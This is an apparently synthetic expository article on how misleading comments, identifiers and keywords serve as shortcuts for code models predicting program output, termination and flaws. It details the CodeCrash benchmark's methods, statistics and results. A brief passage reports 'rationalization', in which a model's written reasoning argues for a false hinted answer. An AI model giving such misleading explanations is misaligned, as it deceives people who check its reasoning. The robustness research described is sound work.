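# Spurious correlations in code models: comments and keywords as shortcuts for predicting program properties

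## Program properties, lexical cues and shortcuts

A code model is a machine-learning model, usually a large language model, that takes program text as input. Programmers use code models to write and repair software and to answer questions about existing software, such as what a function returns, whether a loop ends, or whether an attacker could exploit a piece of code. The code determines the answers, but program text also contains material that has no effect when the program runs, mainly comments and descriptive names. In ordinary software this material mostly agrees with the code, so a model can often answer correctly without working out what the program does. Answering this way is a shortcut, and it produces wrong answers when the words and the code disagree.

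### What a code model receives

Before a language model processes a program, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, short strings that the model handles one by one. A compiler also starts by splitting text into tokens, but follows the grammar of the programming language. In `x+1` it finds an identifier, an operator and a number, and extra spaces make no difference. Identifiers are the names a programmer chooses for functions, variables and parameters. Keywords, such as `while` and `return`, are reserved words; according to Python's reference manual, they cannot be used as ordinary identifiers.

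A language model's tokenizer does not use these categories. It starts from single characters or bytes and merges the fragments that occur together most often in a large body of text. In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) show that the string `.factorial` becomes the tokens `.factor` and `ial`, while adding a space after the dot yields a dot and the whole word "factorial". In one of their examples, that space alone turned a wrong translation of a program into a correct one. They tested nine models on changes of spacing and naming style that did not affect what the programs do. The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right in 6.09% of the cases where such a change altered the tokens.

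The difference between compilers and code models is clearest in how they handle comments. GCC, a widely used C compiler, replaces each comment with a single space at an early stage. According to Python's manual, comments are not tokens, although a comment in the first two lines of a file can declare its character encoding. Unless someone strips the comments first, a code model receives them as tokens in the same sequence as the code, so its input can include both a loop and the words "this loop always ends".

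Any word or symbol in that sequence can be a lexical cue, something a model can use to predict a fact about the program without working out what the program does.

### Program properties

A program property is a fact about a program that is determined by its code. The most familiar example is output, which is what the program prints or returns for a particular input. Anyone can check a predicted output by running the program. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) gave seven model settings 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, without tools or any way to run the code. The best setting, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, predicted the final output correctly for 93.0% of the inputs chosen to give shorter runs and 77.0% of those chosen to give longer ones. With minimum reasoning, the same model scored 46.2%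 and 32.9%. Answering directly, without first writing out reasoning steps, is clearly the weaker mode for this task. The low scores show how often the model had to answer without having worked the answer out, but they don't prove that it relied on cues.

The second example is termination, which means that a program halts on every input rather than running forever on some. Each program either has this property or doesn't, but Turing proved that no algorithm can decide which for all programs. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,328 C programs from a software-verification competition, of which 65.6% halt on all inputs. GPT-5, a model from 2025, reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.98 for the halting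 programs and 0.97 for the rest. GPT-4o, which does no separate reasoning, scored 0.73 and 0.49.

The third example is a security flaw, such as a line that can write past the end of an array when an attacker supplies a long enough input. Whether the flaw exists depends on the code that leads to that line, including any check on the input's length. That check is sometimes in another file, in which case a single function doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the code is flawed.

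Some of these properties are easier to guess than others. One of the programs that Chen and colleagues used prints 251502 for an input of 1,002 characters, and no ordinary comment or variable name would lead a model to that number. Whether a program terminates or contains a flaw is a yes-or-no question, so random guessing is right about half the time. On the competition programs, a model that always answered "halts" would be right 65.6% of the time. Even a weak cue can easily raise accuracy above these rates.

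A correct verdict alone is therefore little evidence of how a model reached it. Sultan and colleagues also required the model to support each verdict of "can run forever" with a graph of the endless loop, which a verification tool then checked. The tool accepted the graph for only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "can run forever" verdicts. An accepted graph is much better evidence of analysis than the verdict alone, but a rejected one is poor evidence of guessing because such graphs are fiddly to produce.

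### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 programs in a training set never halt, and that the keyword `while` occurs in 450 of them and in 50 of the 500 that halt.

| | Contains `while` | No `while` | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never halts | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Halts | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The rule "contains `while`, so never halts" gets 450 programs right in each row, or 900 out of 1,000 (90%), without analyzing any loop. But if a new project also has as many halting programs as non-halting ones, and `while` occurs in 80% of each class, the rule is right about 80% of the programs that never halt and 20% of those that halt, so its accuracy is 50%. The accuracy is the same for any share q of programs containing `while`, as long as q is equal in both classes, because q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2.

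The rule can do worse than that when the classes are unequal. If 34.4% of the programs can run forever, as in the competition set, and `while` occurs in 80% of both classes, the rule is right about 41% of the time. Always answering "halts" would be right 65.6% of the time.

The link between `while` and non-termination in the first 1,000 programs is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a cue and a property that holds in the training data but does not follow from the code's meaning. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) intuitively describes spurious correlations as features that are "useful in the training data but unreliable in general", and notes that people often use the term without a formal definition. A shortcut is the prediction rule that a model learns from such a correlation.

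The term "shortcut" comes from work on neural networks. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. They also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others. In code, words peculiar to one project can provide a similar shortcut.

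Shortcuts are hard to notice because developers commonly test models on a randomly set-aside part of their data. A random sample of the 1,000 programs would contain the same link between `while` and non-termination, so the keyword rule would score about 90% on the test as well, and nobody could tell it from real analysis by the score. Telling them apart requires data from a different source or deliberately altered programs.

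In *Pitfalls in Language Models for Code Intelligence*, She, Liu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 67 studies from 2018 to 2023 and listed spurious correlations among the recurring problems. Their examples include flaw detectors that relied on particular function names and CodeBERT-type models that gave too much weight to keywords.

### Comments, identifiers and keywords

Comments, identifiers and keywords relate differently to what a program does, so a fair test has to treat them differently. Comments are the simplest case. Apart from exceptions such as the encoding line, a programmer can delete, rewrite or falsify every comment in a file without changing the program's behavior, which makes these edits meaning-preserving. If a model's prediction of a program property changes when only the comments change, at least one of the two predictions is wrong, so researchers insert irrelevant or false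 comments to look for shortcuts.

Identifiers connect the place that defines a value with the places that use it, so renaming one occurrence of a variable usually breaks the code, but renaming all of them consistently usually doesn't change its behaviour. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a framework called Face/Off for testing models on renamed code. They leave out cases where consistent renaming does change behaviour, such as programs that look up a name while they run or pass it to outside software. In their standard test, they also leave calls to functions defined elsewhere unchanged. When a snippet calls `encrypt(data)` but doesn't include the function's body, the name may be the best evidence of what the call does.

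Keywords determine behaviour. Here is a loop from the competition programs, where `i` can start at any integer:

```
while (i < 0) {
    if (i != -5) {
        i = i + 1;
    }
}
```

When `i` starts at −3, it climbs to 0 and the loop ends, but when it starts at −8, it climbs to −5 and stays there. The program runs forever exactly when `i` starts at −5 or below. Replacing `while` with `if` makes the program halt on every input, so a correct analysis must take the keyword into account. But the keyword alone doesn't determine whether the program can run forever, because deleting the minus sign in front of the 5 also makes it halt on every input, with `while` still in place.

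Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give this distinction a precise form. They work with ordinary language, and their counterpart to `while` is the word "not", which affects whether a film review is favourable but can't decide it alone. Let X be a feature of a text, x its value, and Y the correct label. Write Y(X = x) for the label that the text would have if one set the feature to x and left the rest alone. In a fixed context, they define a probability of necessity and a probability of sufficiency:

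PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y )

PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y )

PN is the chance that removing the feature changes the label, and PS is the chance that adding it produces the label. Both are zero for a comment, because comments don't affect the program's behaviour. They are also zero for an identifier if the renaming is consistent and harmless. In the loop above, the PN of `while` for "can run forever" is high, as the swap to `if` showed. Its PS is generally low. For example, changing `if (x > 0) x = x - 1;` to a `while` loop produces a program that still halts for every integer.

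Joshi and colleagues call any feature with a PS below one spurious to some degree, and admit that this may include every feature. By that definition `while` is spurious, even though a perfect analyst has to take it into account. It seems clearer to reserve "spurious" for the correlation. Loops make non-termination possible, so some association between `while` and running forever is real, but the 90% in the invented training set is mostly an accident of which programs somebody collected. Such accidents happen easily. The prompt that Sultan and colleagues gave to every model contained two worked examples, one that runs forever and uses `while`, and one that halts and uses `for`. Nothing in their results suggests that the better models learned this pairing, but a model that had learned only the pairing would have got both examples right.

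This distinction also affects how to test for shortcuts. For a comment or a name, one can change the cue and check that the prediction stays the same. Changing a keyword may also change the correct answer, so the test has to keep the keyword and change the code around it, as with the minus sign. The changed code may then be harder for unrelated reasons. Joshi and colleagues show how much this can matter in a task where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. High word overlap between the two sentences can serve as a cue for "yes". On sentence pairs with high overlap where the right answer was "no", RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, scored 56.2% on one test set and 93.6% on another. The first set required grammatical knowledge that the model had rarely needed in training, so its low score reflected both reliance on the cue and the difficulty of the sentences.

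### When a cue is worth using

Using cues is still reasonable, because most programmers don't write comments to deceive, and a function called `sort_descending` usually sorts in descending order. Shen and colleagues describe the information in names as "often useful rather than spurious by default", and point out that human programmers use such cues too. People look for recognisable landmarks in code, and misleading ones can give them a false first impression. A model that ignored all comments and names would lose evidence, especially when part of the program is out of view.

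Following a cue is a mistake when the code contradicts it. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*. They wrote 45 short Python functions whose names or comments matched the code, then made two conflicting versions of each, one by changing a word in the name or comment (such as "even" to "odd") and the other by changing only the code (such as a 0 to a 1). Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted the functions' outputs by answering directly. Their accuracy was on average 39.7 percentage points lower on the conflicting versions, and many of the wrong answers were exactly what the misleading words implied. The drop doesn't estimate how often models go wrong on everyday code, because these models are small by current standards and the researchers kept only functions where the conflict affected at least one of them.

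There is also evidence against reliance on shortcuts. On a separate termination benchmark, Sultan and colleagues report that replacing function and variable names with anonymous ones did not reduce the models' accuracy. They also asked models for the exact set of inputs on which each of 40 short programs runs forever, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a logically equivalent answer in 87% of attempts. For the loop above, CWM, a code model from Meta, correctly answered that `i` must start at −5 or below, which it could not have inferred from the presence of `while`. However, removing names is a milder test than making them misleading, and *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that misleading names increased the errors that models made with high confidence. Sultan and colleagues leave systematic tests with meaning-preserving changes to future work.

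The right response to a conflict between a comment and code also depends on the question. Suppose a function returns the odd numbers in a list, but its comment describes it as returning the even ones. A model asked for the output should answer with the odd numbers, because the code determines the output. If asked whether the function has a bug, the model should give the comment a lot of weight, since it may be the only record of what the programmer wanted.

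## How distracting comments are written, inserted and scored

Distracting comments are irrelevant or false comments that researchers insert into code to look for shortcuts. They are called misleading comments if they contradict the code, and false hints if they also point to a particular wrong answer. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates 17 language models on a test with such comments, built from 1,279 questions about Python programs.

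### The CodeCrash procedure

Eight hundred of the questions are about short functions that a language model wrote. The other 479 are about 85 solutions that people submitted to LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. In the main task, the model being tested receives a function and a call to it, such as `f(17)`, and must give the call's return value.

Lam and colleagues first parse each program into an abstract syntax tree, in which every function definition, loop, condition and assignment is a node with its parts below it. Python's tree has no nodes for comments, so turning the tree back into text produces the same program with uniform formatting and no comments. This version is the baseline. If the original comments were left in, a false comment could end up next to a true one, and the two might offset each other. Docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write as strings at the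 top of a function, are in the tree, so they have to be removed separately.

The false comments go at eight kinds of tree node, including function definitions, return statements, loops, conditions and variable assignments. For each kind, the researchers had GPT-4o write comments that would fit almost any program. For assignments, they asked for neutral, realistic sentences that misrepresent the variable as useless, and ruled out anything absurd or humorous. One result was "The '{variable}' variable is a placeholder for future functionality", where a script fills in the name. The researchers then reviewed the output by hand and kept comments that were generic and plainly wrong, with 20 for each kind of node and 5 for each common operation on lists, sets and strings, such as `append` or `sort`. A generic comment can still be true by accident, since some functions assign a variable and never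 use it.

The script inserts a comment at each eligible node with probability p. A function with six eligible nodes gets three comments on average when p is 0.5 and six when p is 1, the value used in the main experiments. In a separate test, Lam and colleagues raised p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and saw accuracy fall as the comments became denser. They take this to confirm that the method works. But a higher p adds more text as well as more falsehoods, and the test can't separate their effects on accuracy.

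Before querying a model, the researchers run the altered program on the given input to confirm that it still works, but this checks only one input. For comments, a stricter check takes almost no effort. The commented program can be parsed to confirm that its syntax tree has the same structure as the baseline's.

To get direct answers, the researchers then prompt the model with two worked examples and an instruction to output only the answer. They allow 200 tokens and collect three answers per question. To have the model reason step by step first, they give one worked example, allow 2,000 tokens, and collect one answer per question. Accuracy is the share of correct answers.

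False hints are written differently, because each one has to fit its program. Lam and colleagues gave GPT-4o the code and the correct result, and told it to replace the result with a wrong one that still seemed consistent with the code. After checking that the new result was wrong, they put it in a comment at the function definition or a return statement. For one function that returned 2, the hint was "The return value is 3". A generic comment can also suggest a particular wrong answer. In the same example, the generic comment on the return line said the function maps every input to zero.

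Other recipes mix different kinds of comments much more. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses a prompt to generate comments that combine wildly inaccurate descriptions with unrelated facts, inside jokes and philosophical ramblings, while leaving the program's logic unchanged. If a model does worse on the resulting code, nobody can tell whether the false descriptions or the jokes were responsible.

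### One function in five versions

Separating the possible causes takes several versions of the same program. The following function adds up the numbers in a list that are greater than 2:

```
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n > 2:
            total = total + n
    return total
```

The call `f([1, 2, 3, 4])` halts and returns 3 + 4 = 7. The first version is the unmodified function, and each of the other four adds one line directly below `def f(nums):`.

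| Version | Added line | What a changed answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | (none) | The model's answers vary from run to run |
| Irrelevant comment | `# The style guide covers names on another page.` | Added text of any kind can affect the answer |
| Absent keyword | `# The style guide covers while on another page.` | The word `while` affects the answer |
| Contradiction | `# The result stays the same whatever the numbers.` | The false statement affects the answer |
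| False hint | `# The result here comes out at exactly 10.` | If the new answer is 10, the model probably took it from the comment |

These interpretations hold only if the differences recur across many programs and the researcher compares the right versions. Some variation between runs is normal, because language models usually choose their tokens partly at random. Lam and colleagues kept the randomness low, and the three direct answers to a question were either all right or all wrong in 95.8% of cases. An irrelevant comment therefore counts as having an effect only if it changes answers more often than running the model again does.

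The keyword version should be compared with the irrelevant one, since they differ by only a single word of the same length. Mentioning `while` is unlikely to affect a model's prediction of a sum, so it is better here to ask whether the call halts. If a model answers "halts" when the comment mentions `names` and "runs forever" when it mentions `while`, and does so across many programs, it is probably using the word as a cue. A model could learn that shortcut from a training set like the invented one above, in which `while` usually appeared in programs that never halted.

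The contradictory comment is false for this function but doesn't suggest a particular number. If it changes more answers than the irrelevant comment does, its content matters. The model may have treated the comment as true, or the conflict may have disrupted its analysis in some other way. We can't tell which from the answer alone.

The false hint gives the clearest result, because a model that answers 10 has given the number in the comment. But 10 is also the sum of all four numbers, which a model would get by overlooking the `if`. Plausible hints tend to have this problem, so the researcher has to know how often the model answers 10 without any comment. If the hint changes the answer to 4 instead, the model has reacted to the hint without copying it.

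All four comments are eight words long, and only one contains a Python keyword. Keeping keywords out of the other three takes some care, since ordinary words such as `is`, `not`, `in` and `for` are Python keywords too.

### The same messages as print statements

Lam and colleagues also take false messages from the same pool and insert them as print statements. In the function above, such a line might be `print('This loop has no effect on the result.')`. It prints a sentence, but the function still returns 7.

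The comparison helps show whether the format matters. If comments lower a model's accuracy and print statements don't, the model gives special weight to comments. If both lower it about equally, as they did on average in CodeCrash under direct answering, the words seem to matter wherever they appear. The comparison is also useful in practice because a simple filter that strips out comments would leave the print statements.

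The two formats aren't perfectly matched. A print statement adds code as well as words and changes what the program displays, so it suits questions about the return value but not about everything the program prints. The script also picks messages at random, so the two versions of a program can contain different sentences, which makes the comparison more reliable for averages over many programs than for any single one.

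### Controls for length and unfamiliar input

CodeCrash compares programs with false comments to programs with no comments. A drop in accuracy could therefore come from the false statements, the extra length, or having comments on nearly every line, which models may have rarely seen in training.

Length can matter even when the added text means nothing. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put strings of made-up words in front of exam questions and found that the effect on individual questions tended to grow with the length of the added text. Their standard addition was 10,000 tokens, far longer than the comments in a short function, and the questions weren't about code. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of the drop in CodeCrash comes from length, but they are a good reason to measure it.

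To separate the effect of what the false comments say from the effect of adding text, researchers can make another set of programs with irrelevant comments at the same nodes and with the same number of tokens. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the programs without comments, 77% with irrelevant comments and 70% with false comments. Then 3 of the 10 percentage points lost are due to the added text, and the other 7 to what the false comments say. Matching the number of characters isn't enough, because a tokenizer can split two sentences of equal length into different numbers of tokens.

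Irrelevant comments may look odd, since programmers seldom write about style guides in the middle of a loop. Accurate comments at the same places look more natural, but they may reveal the answer and raise accuracy above the baseline. It is best to include both. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) did something similar for security flaws, using versions of each program that had identical code but different comments: none, accurate ones, neutral ones that don't mention security, and several deceptive kinds.

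### Four measures

Suppose a model predicts the outputs of 100 programs, first without comments and then with a false hint in each. The following table sorts the programs by both results.

| | Right with hint | Wrong with hint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without hint | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Wrong without hint | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Suppose also that the model gave a different wrong answer the second time for 6 of the 16 programs it got wrong both times. Finally, suppose that 14 of the 28 wrong answers with the hint were exactly what the hint suggested. We can calculate four measures from these numbers.

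| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in percentage points | 80 − 72 | 8 points |
| Relative drop | (80 − 72) / 80 | 10% |
| Share of answers changed | (12 + 4 + 6) / 100 | 22% |
| Share of errors that match the hint | 14 / 28 | 50% |

The first two measures are easy to confuse. A fall from 90% to 80% and a fall from 40% to 30% are both drops of 10 points, but the relative drops are about 11% and 25%, so relative drops make weak models look more fragile. The average drop of 23.2% that Lam and colleagues report for CodeCrash is relative, and comments account for only part of it. They describe an average that gives half its weight to changes to the code itself, such as renamed variables and added code that never runs. False hints get a quarter of the weight, and generic comments and print statements get an eighth each.

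The share of answers changed includes changes that accuracy misses, such as those from one wrong answer to another. It needs a baseline from repeated runs, because models can change their answers even when the input stays the same. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed commercial models' answers about as often as repeating the same question. Only gpt-6-luna changed its answers clearly more often after reordering.

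The share of errors that match the hint is the most direct evidence that a model used the comment, but it also needs a baseline. If 14 errors match the hints when they are present, but 2 of the 20 errors made without hints already had those values, the hints are associated with 12 additional matching answers. Researchers can't calculate this share for generic comments that don't suggest an answer.

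Another approach is to count how often the model points out flaws. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, adapted the eight-node method to requests for new code and combined it with other kinds of flawed request, such as ones with missing information. GPT-4.1 reported the flaw in 23% of these requests on its own, and in 81% when the prompt told it to check for errors. The first figure is therefore a poor measure of what the model can detect when told to check.

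### The exact McNemar test

An 8-point drop on 100 programs could be luck. Because the model answers the same questions with and without the hint, researchers can check this with the exact McNemar test, which is made for paired answers. The test uses only the programs where the model's answer changed from right to wrong (losses) or from wrong to right (gains).

If the comments made no difference to accuracy, each of these changes would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. Call the number of losses b and the number of gains c, let n = b + c, and let m be the smaller of b and c. The two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

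p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and p is capped at 1. With 10 losses and no gains, the only term in the bracket is C(10, 0) = 1, so p = 2/1,024, or about 0.002. With 5 losses and no gains, p = 2/32, or about 0.063, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The example with 100 programs had 12 losses and 4 gains, which gives a p of about 0.077. With 8 losses and no gains, the drop would still be 8 points, but p would be about 0.008. Changes in both directions make it harder to tell a real drop from chance.

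The test assumes that the programs are independent. The 479 LeetCode questions in CodeCrash come from 85 solutions, so many of them share a function, and a comment that confuses a model about one call may confuse it about the others too. Counting them as 479 separate pieces of evidence would tend to make p too small, as would counting three answers to one question as three programs. When many models are tested, p may also fall below 0.05 for one of them by luck. Thornton notes that a standard correction for five models would lower the threshold to 0.01.

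A high p-value doesn't establish that comments have no effect. Thornton estimates that with 100 programs and a threshold of 0.10, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 5 percentage points in accuracy, which seems too optimistic. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of going from right to wrong and none improves, the result reaches that threshold only with at least five losses, which happens about 56% of the time. A threshold of 0.05 requires at least six losses, which happens about 38% of the time. If the true loss is 10 points, the chance of at least six losses is about 94%, so 100 programs are enough to reliably detect a large effect but not a small one.

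A low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the drop, but the drop may still come from added length or unfamiliar input rather than the model's reliance on the comment. Only the controls can distinguish these causes.

The test also cannot detect changes that cancel out. In Thornton's experiment, deceptive comments lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B only from 72% to 71%, with a p-value of 1. But the model's result changed on 23 of the 100 programs, with 12 losses and 11 gains. Thornton ran each version only once, so it is unclear how many of those changes the comments caused and how many would have happened on a second run anyway.

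Zhang and colleagues have a measure for this situation. They ask each question many times with and without the added text, and estimate the change Δᵢ in the model's chance of answering question i correctly. The average of Δᵢ over all N questions is the ordinary change in accuracy. To get what they call instability, they drop the signs before averaging:

Instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

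If the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on one question and falls from 0.9 to 0.5 on another, the average change is zero, but the instability, which is the average absolute change, is 0.4. Random variation alone would make the instability positive, since absolute values can't cancel. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulate experiments in which the added text has no effect, by drawing repeatedly from the answers given without it. They then subtract the average instability of these simulations from the measured instability.

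After this correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an instability of 4.8 percentage points on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, although its average accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. On the 10% of questions where the made-up words did the most harm, its accuracy fell by 15.9 points. The same calculation would work for comments in code, with irrelevant comments of equal length as the comparison, but it takes many more queries. Zhang and colleagues collected 20 answers per question with the added text and 20 without.

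## Misleading comments and the prediction of a program's output

In the published version of *CodeCrash*, Lam and colleagues report that 17 language models lost an average of 23.2% of their accuracy in predicting outputs when they answered directly, and 13.8% when they reasoned in writing first. Both averages also cover changes to the code itself, so neither measures the effect of false comments alone. The preprint breaks the results down by kind of change, and its overall averages (23.2% and 13.7%) are almost the same as the published ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

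### Accuracy under direct answering

On programs without comments, the 17 models predicted 57.4% of outputs correctly on average. The preprint by Lam and colleagues gives these average changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Change | 800 short functions | 479 LeetCode questions | All 1,279 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic false comments | −12.0 | −16.0 | −13.5 |
| False print statements | −12.3 | −15.0 | −13.3 |
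| False hints | −7.1 | −17.8 | −11.1 |
| Changes to the code | −13.2 | −15.5 | −14.0 |

Generic comments lowered average accuracy from 57.4% to about 44%, a net loss of nearly a quarter of the correct answers. The last row combines three changes: replacing names with placeholders such as `Var_1`, rewriting conditions in a roundabout form, and adding code that never runs. Applied separately, these lowered accuracy by 4.6, 1.6 and 6.5 points, respectively. False comments on otherwise unchanged code lowered it about as much as all three changes together, though some of that drop may come from the presence of added text rather than its content.

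Print statements did as much damage as comments on average, but individual models were more affected by one format than the other. Qwen2.5-7B lost 21.7 points with comments and 15.3 with print statements, while Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 10.5 with comments and 16.7 with print statements. For 14 of the 17 models, the format that did more harm on the short functions also did more harm on the LeetCode questions. If each match were a coin toss, 14 or more matches would occur less than 1% of the time.

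A false hint is a single short comment, so most of the 17.8 points that the models lost on the LeetCode questions must be due to the hint's content rather than its length. But the accuracy figures don't show how many of the wrong answers were the ones given in the hints.

Models that lost little accuracy with generic comments often lost much more with false hints. On the LeetCode questions, generic comments lowered the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 73.8% to 66.7%, but false hints lowered it to 41.8%. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the opposite pattern, falling from 66.0% to 31.7% with generic comments but only to 53.1% with false hints. The ranking of two models can therefore reverse when the kind of comment changes.

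Lam and colleagues think that models use hints as shortcuts when a program is too complex for them to work out. That would explain why hints did more than twice as much harm on the LeetCode questions, whose programs are more complex. But without hints, the models were nearly as accurate on those questions (54.4%) as on the short functions (59.3%), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly more accurate on the LeetCode questions. Difficulty alone therefore seems a poor explanation. The hints may also have been more convincing on the LeetCode questions. If the right answer is a small whole number, a wrong one can look just as plausible, as in the example where the function returned 2 and the hint gave 3.

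### Model size and comment density

Larger models coped better with generic comments. The two families with the most sizes in the test show this clearly, with changes given relative to each model's own baseline:

| Model | Baseline accuracy | Generic comments | False hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.6% | −51% | −38% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.4% | −37% | −14% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.9% | −24% | −20% |
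| Qwen2.5 72B | 58.1% | −15% | −25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | −25% | −25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.9% | −22% | −17% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.7% | −10% | −14% |

In percentage points, Llama 3.1 8B lost less accuracy to misleading comments than the 70B model (8.8 against 11.4) because it had fewer correct answers to lose. The benefit of size is much less clear for hints, which reduced the 72B Qwen model's accuracy more than the 14B model's.

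GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also lost a smaller share of their accuracy to generic comments than the smaller models in their families did. The Gemini models were an exception, as Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 27% of its accuracy and the lighter Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 21%. Newer versions didn't always lose less than older ones. Llama 3.3 70B lost 15%, compared with 22% for its predecessor, but Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 36%, compared with 21% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

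Lam and colleagues also conclude that specialised training on code makes models more robust. The code-specialised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did slightly better than the general 32B model on their overall average, but worse on generic comments alone, where it lost 28% and the general model lost 24%. Training on more code doesn't necessarily teach a model to distrust comments, and there is no obvious reason it should if most comments in that code are accurate.

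Lam and colleagues ran the density test with several Qwen models on the short functions, and the smaller models lost accuracy faster as the false comments became denser. The decline wasn't perfectly smooth, which is unsurprising because the comments' positions and messages were random. At low density, a false comment may be next to a line that hardly affects the result, while at full density every loop, condition and assignment that does affect it has a false comment beside it.

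### What written reasoning changes

When Lam and colleagues told the models to execute each program step by step in writing before answering, average accuracy on the programs without comments rose from 57.4% to 77.6%. The losses from false text changed as follows:

| False text | Direct, points | With reasoning, points | Direct, relative | With reasoning, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic comments | −13.5 | −11.0 | −24% | −15% |
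| Print statements | −13.3 | −14.6 | −24% | −20% |
| False hints | −11.1 | −4.6 | −20% | −6% |

Reasoning looks more protective against generic comments and print statements in relative terms than in percentage points, because the baseline is higher with reasoning. In points, reasoning reduced the harm from generic comments only slightly, and the harm from print statements rose slightly. The improvement is large by both measures only for false hints.

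Even with false comments in the program, the models averaged about 66.5% when they reasoned, higher than the 57.4% they averaged when they answered directly on programs without comments.

The difference between hints and generic comments may come from where each interferes with a trace. A hint gives only a final value, so a model that has already worked through the loop and reached 2 can compare its result with the hint's 3. A generic comment describes a particular loop or assignment as irrelevant. If the model skips that step as a result, the error carries through to the end, and nothing in the finished trace reveals it.

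Print statements enter the trace even more easily than comments, because a model that executes a program line by line must process each one as a step. Lam and colleagues found that models usually wrote the false sentences into their reasoning and then misread the program because of them.

In their slides for the published version, Lam and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure in written reasoning, which they call distractibility and rationalization, and illustrate both with reasoning by Qwen2.5-72B. In the first, a false sentence diverts the model from following the code. In the second, the model constructs an argument for the hinted answer. Rationalization is more troublesome for anyone who reads the reasoning to check the answer, because the model gives an explanation for its wrong answer.

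Averages again hide large differences between models. With generic comments, reasoning cut GPT-4o's relative loss from 19% to 5% but made no real difference for Llama 3.1 70B (22% and 23%). Reasoning made Gemini 1.5 Flash much more vulnerable to print statements. With reasoning, it answered 76.2% of the LeetCode questions correctly on clean programs, but only 33.8% when the programs contained false print statements. That is lower than the 44.3% it reached on clean programs when answering directly.

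### Telling the model to ignore comments

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to pay attention to comments. Lam and colleagues tried this with three of the stronger models on the LeetCode questions, adding the request to "ignore the comments and any other non-code elements". The table gives the accuracy with generic false comments:

| Model | Mode | No comments | False comments | False comments and instruction |
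|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | 68% | 40% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Reasoning | 92% | 70% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 65% | 46% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Reasoning | 94% | 87% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Direct | 55% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Reasoning | 90% | 85% | 86% |

Under direct answering, the instruction had almost no effect. With reasoning, it recovered a little over half of DeepSeek-V3's loss, a net gain of 57 questions out of 479. The other two models gained 9 and 3 questions. Each model answered each question only once in this mode, so the gain of 3 could easily be luck.

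The instruction probably works through the written reasoning steps, where a model can note that a line is a comment and skip to the next line of code. A model that answers immediately cannot do this, and the comments are in its input whether or not the prompt includes the instruction.

The results for false hints are similar. Under direct answering, the instruction to ignore the hint changed accuracy by less than one point for all three models. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 94.6%, above the 92.1% it reached on programs with neither hint nor instruction. It's hard to see why a false hint and a request to ignore it would lead to better accuracy than no hint. Either accuracy varies by a couple of points between runs, or the instruction itself makes the model more careful. Testing the instruction on the programs without comments would help distinguish these explanations.

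Deleting the comments before sending the code is more reliable than asking, but it throws away accurate comments along with the false ones.

### Reasoning models and false hints

Lam and colleagues separately tested three reasoning models, which developers train to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. These were OpenAI's o3-mini, at low and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B from Alibaba. On programs without comments, they were right at least 93% of the time. Here are their results on the LeetCode questions, with changes in percentage points:

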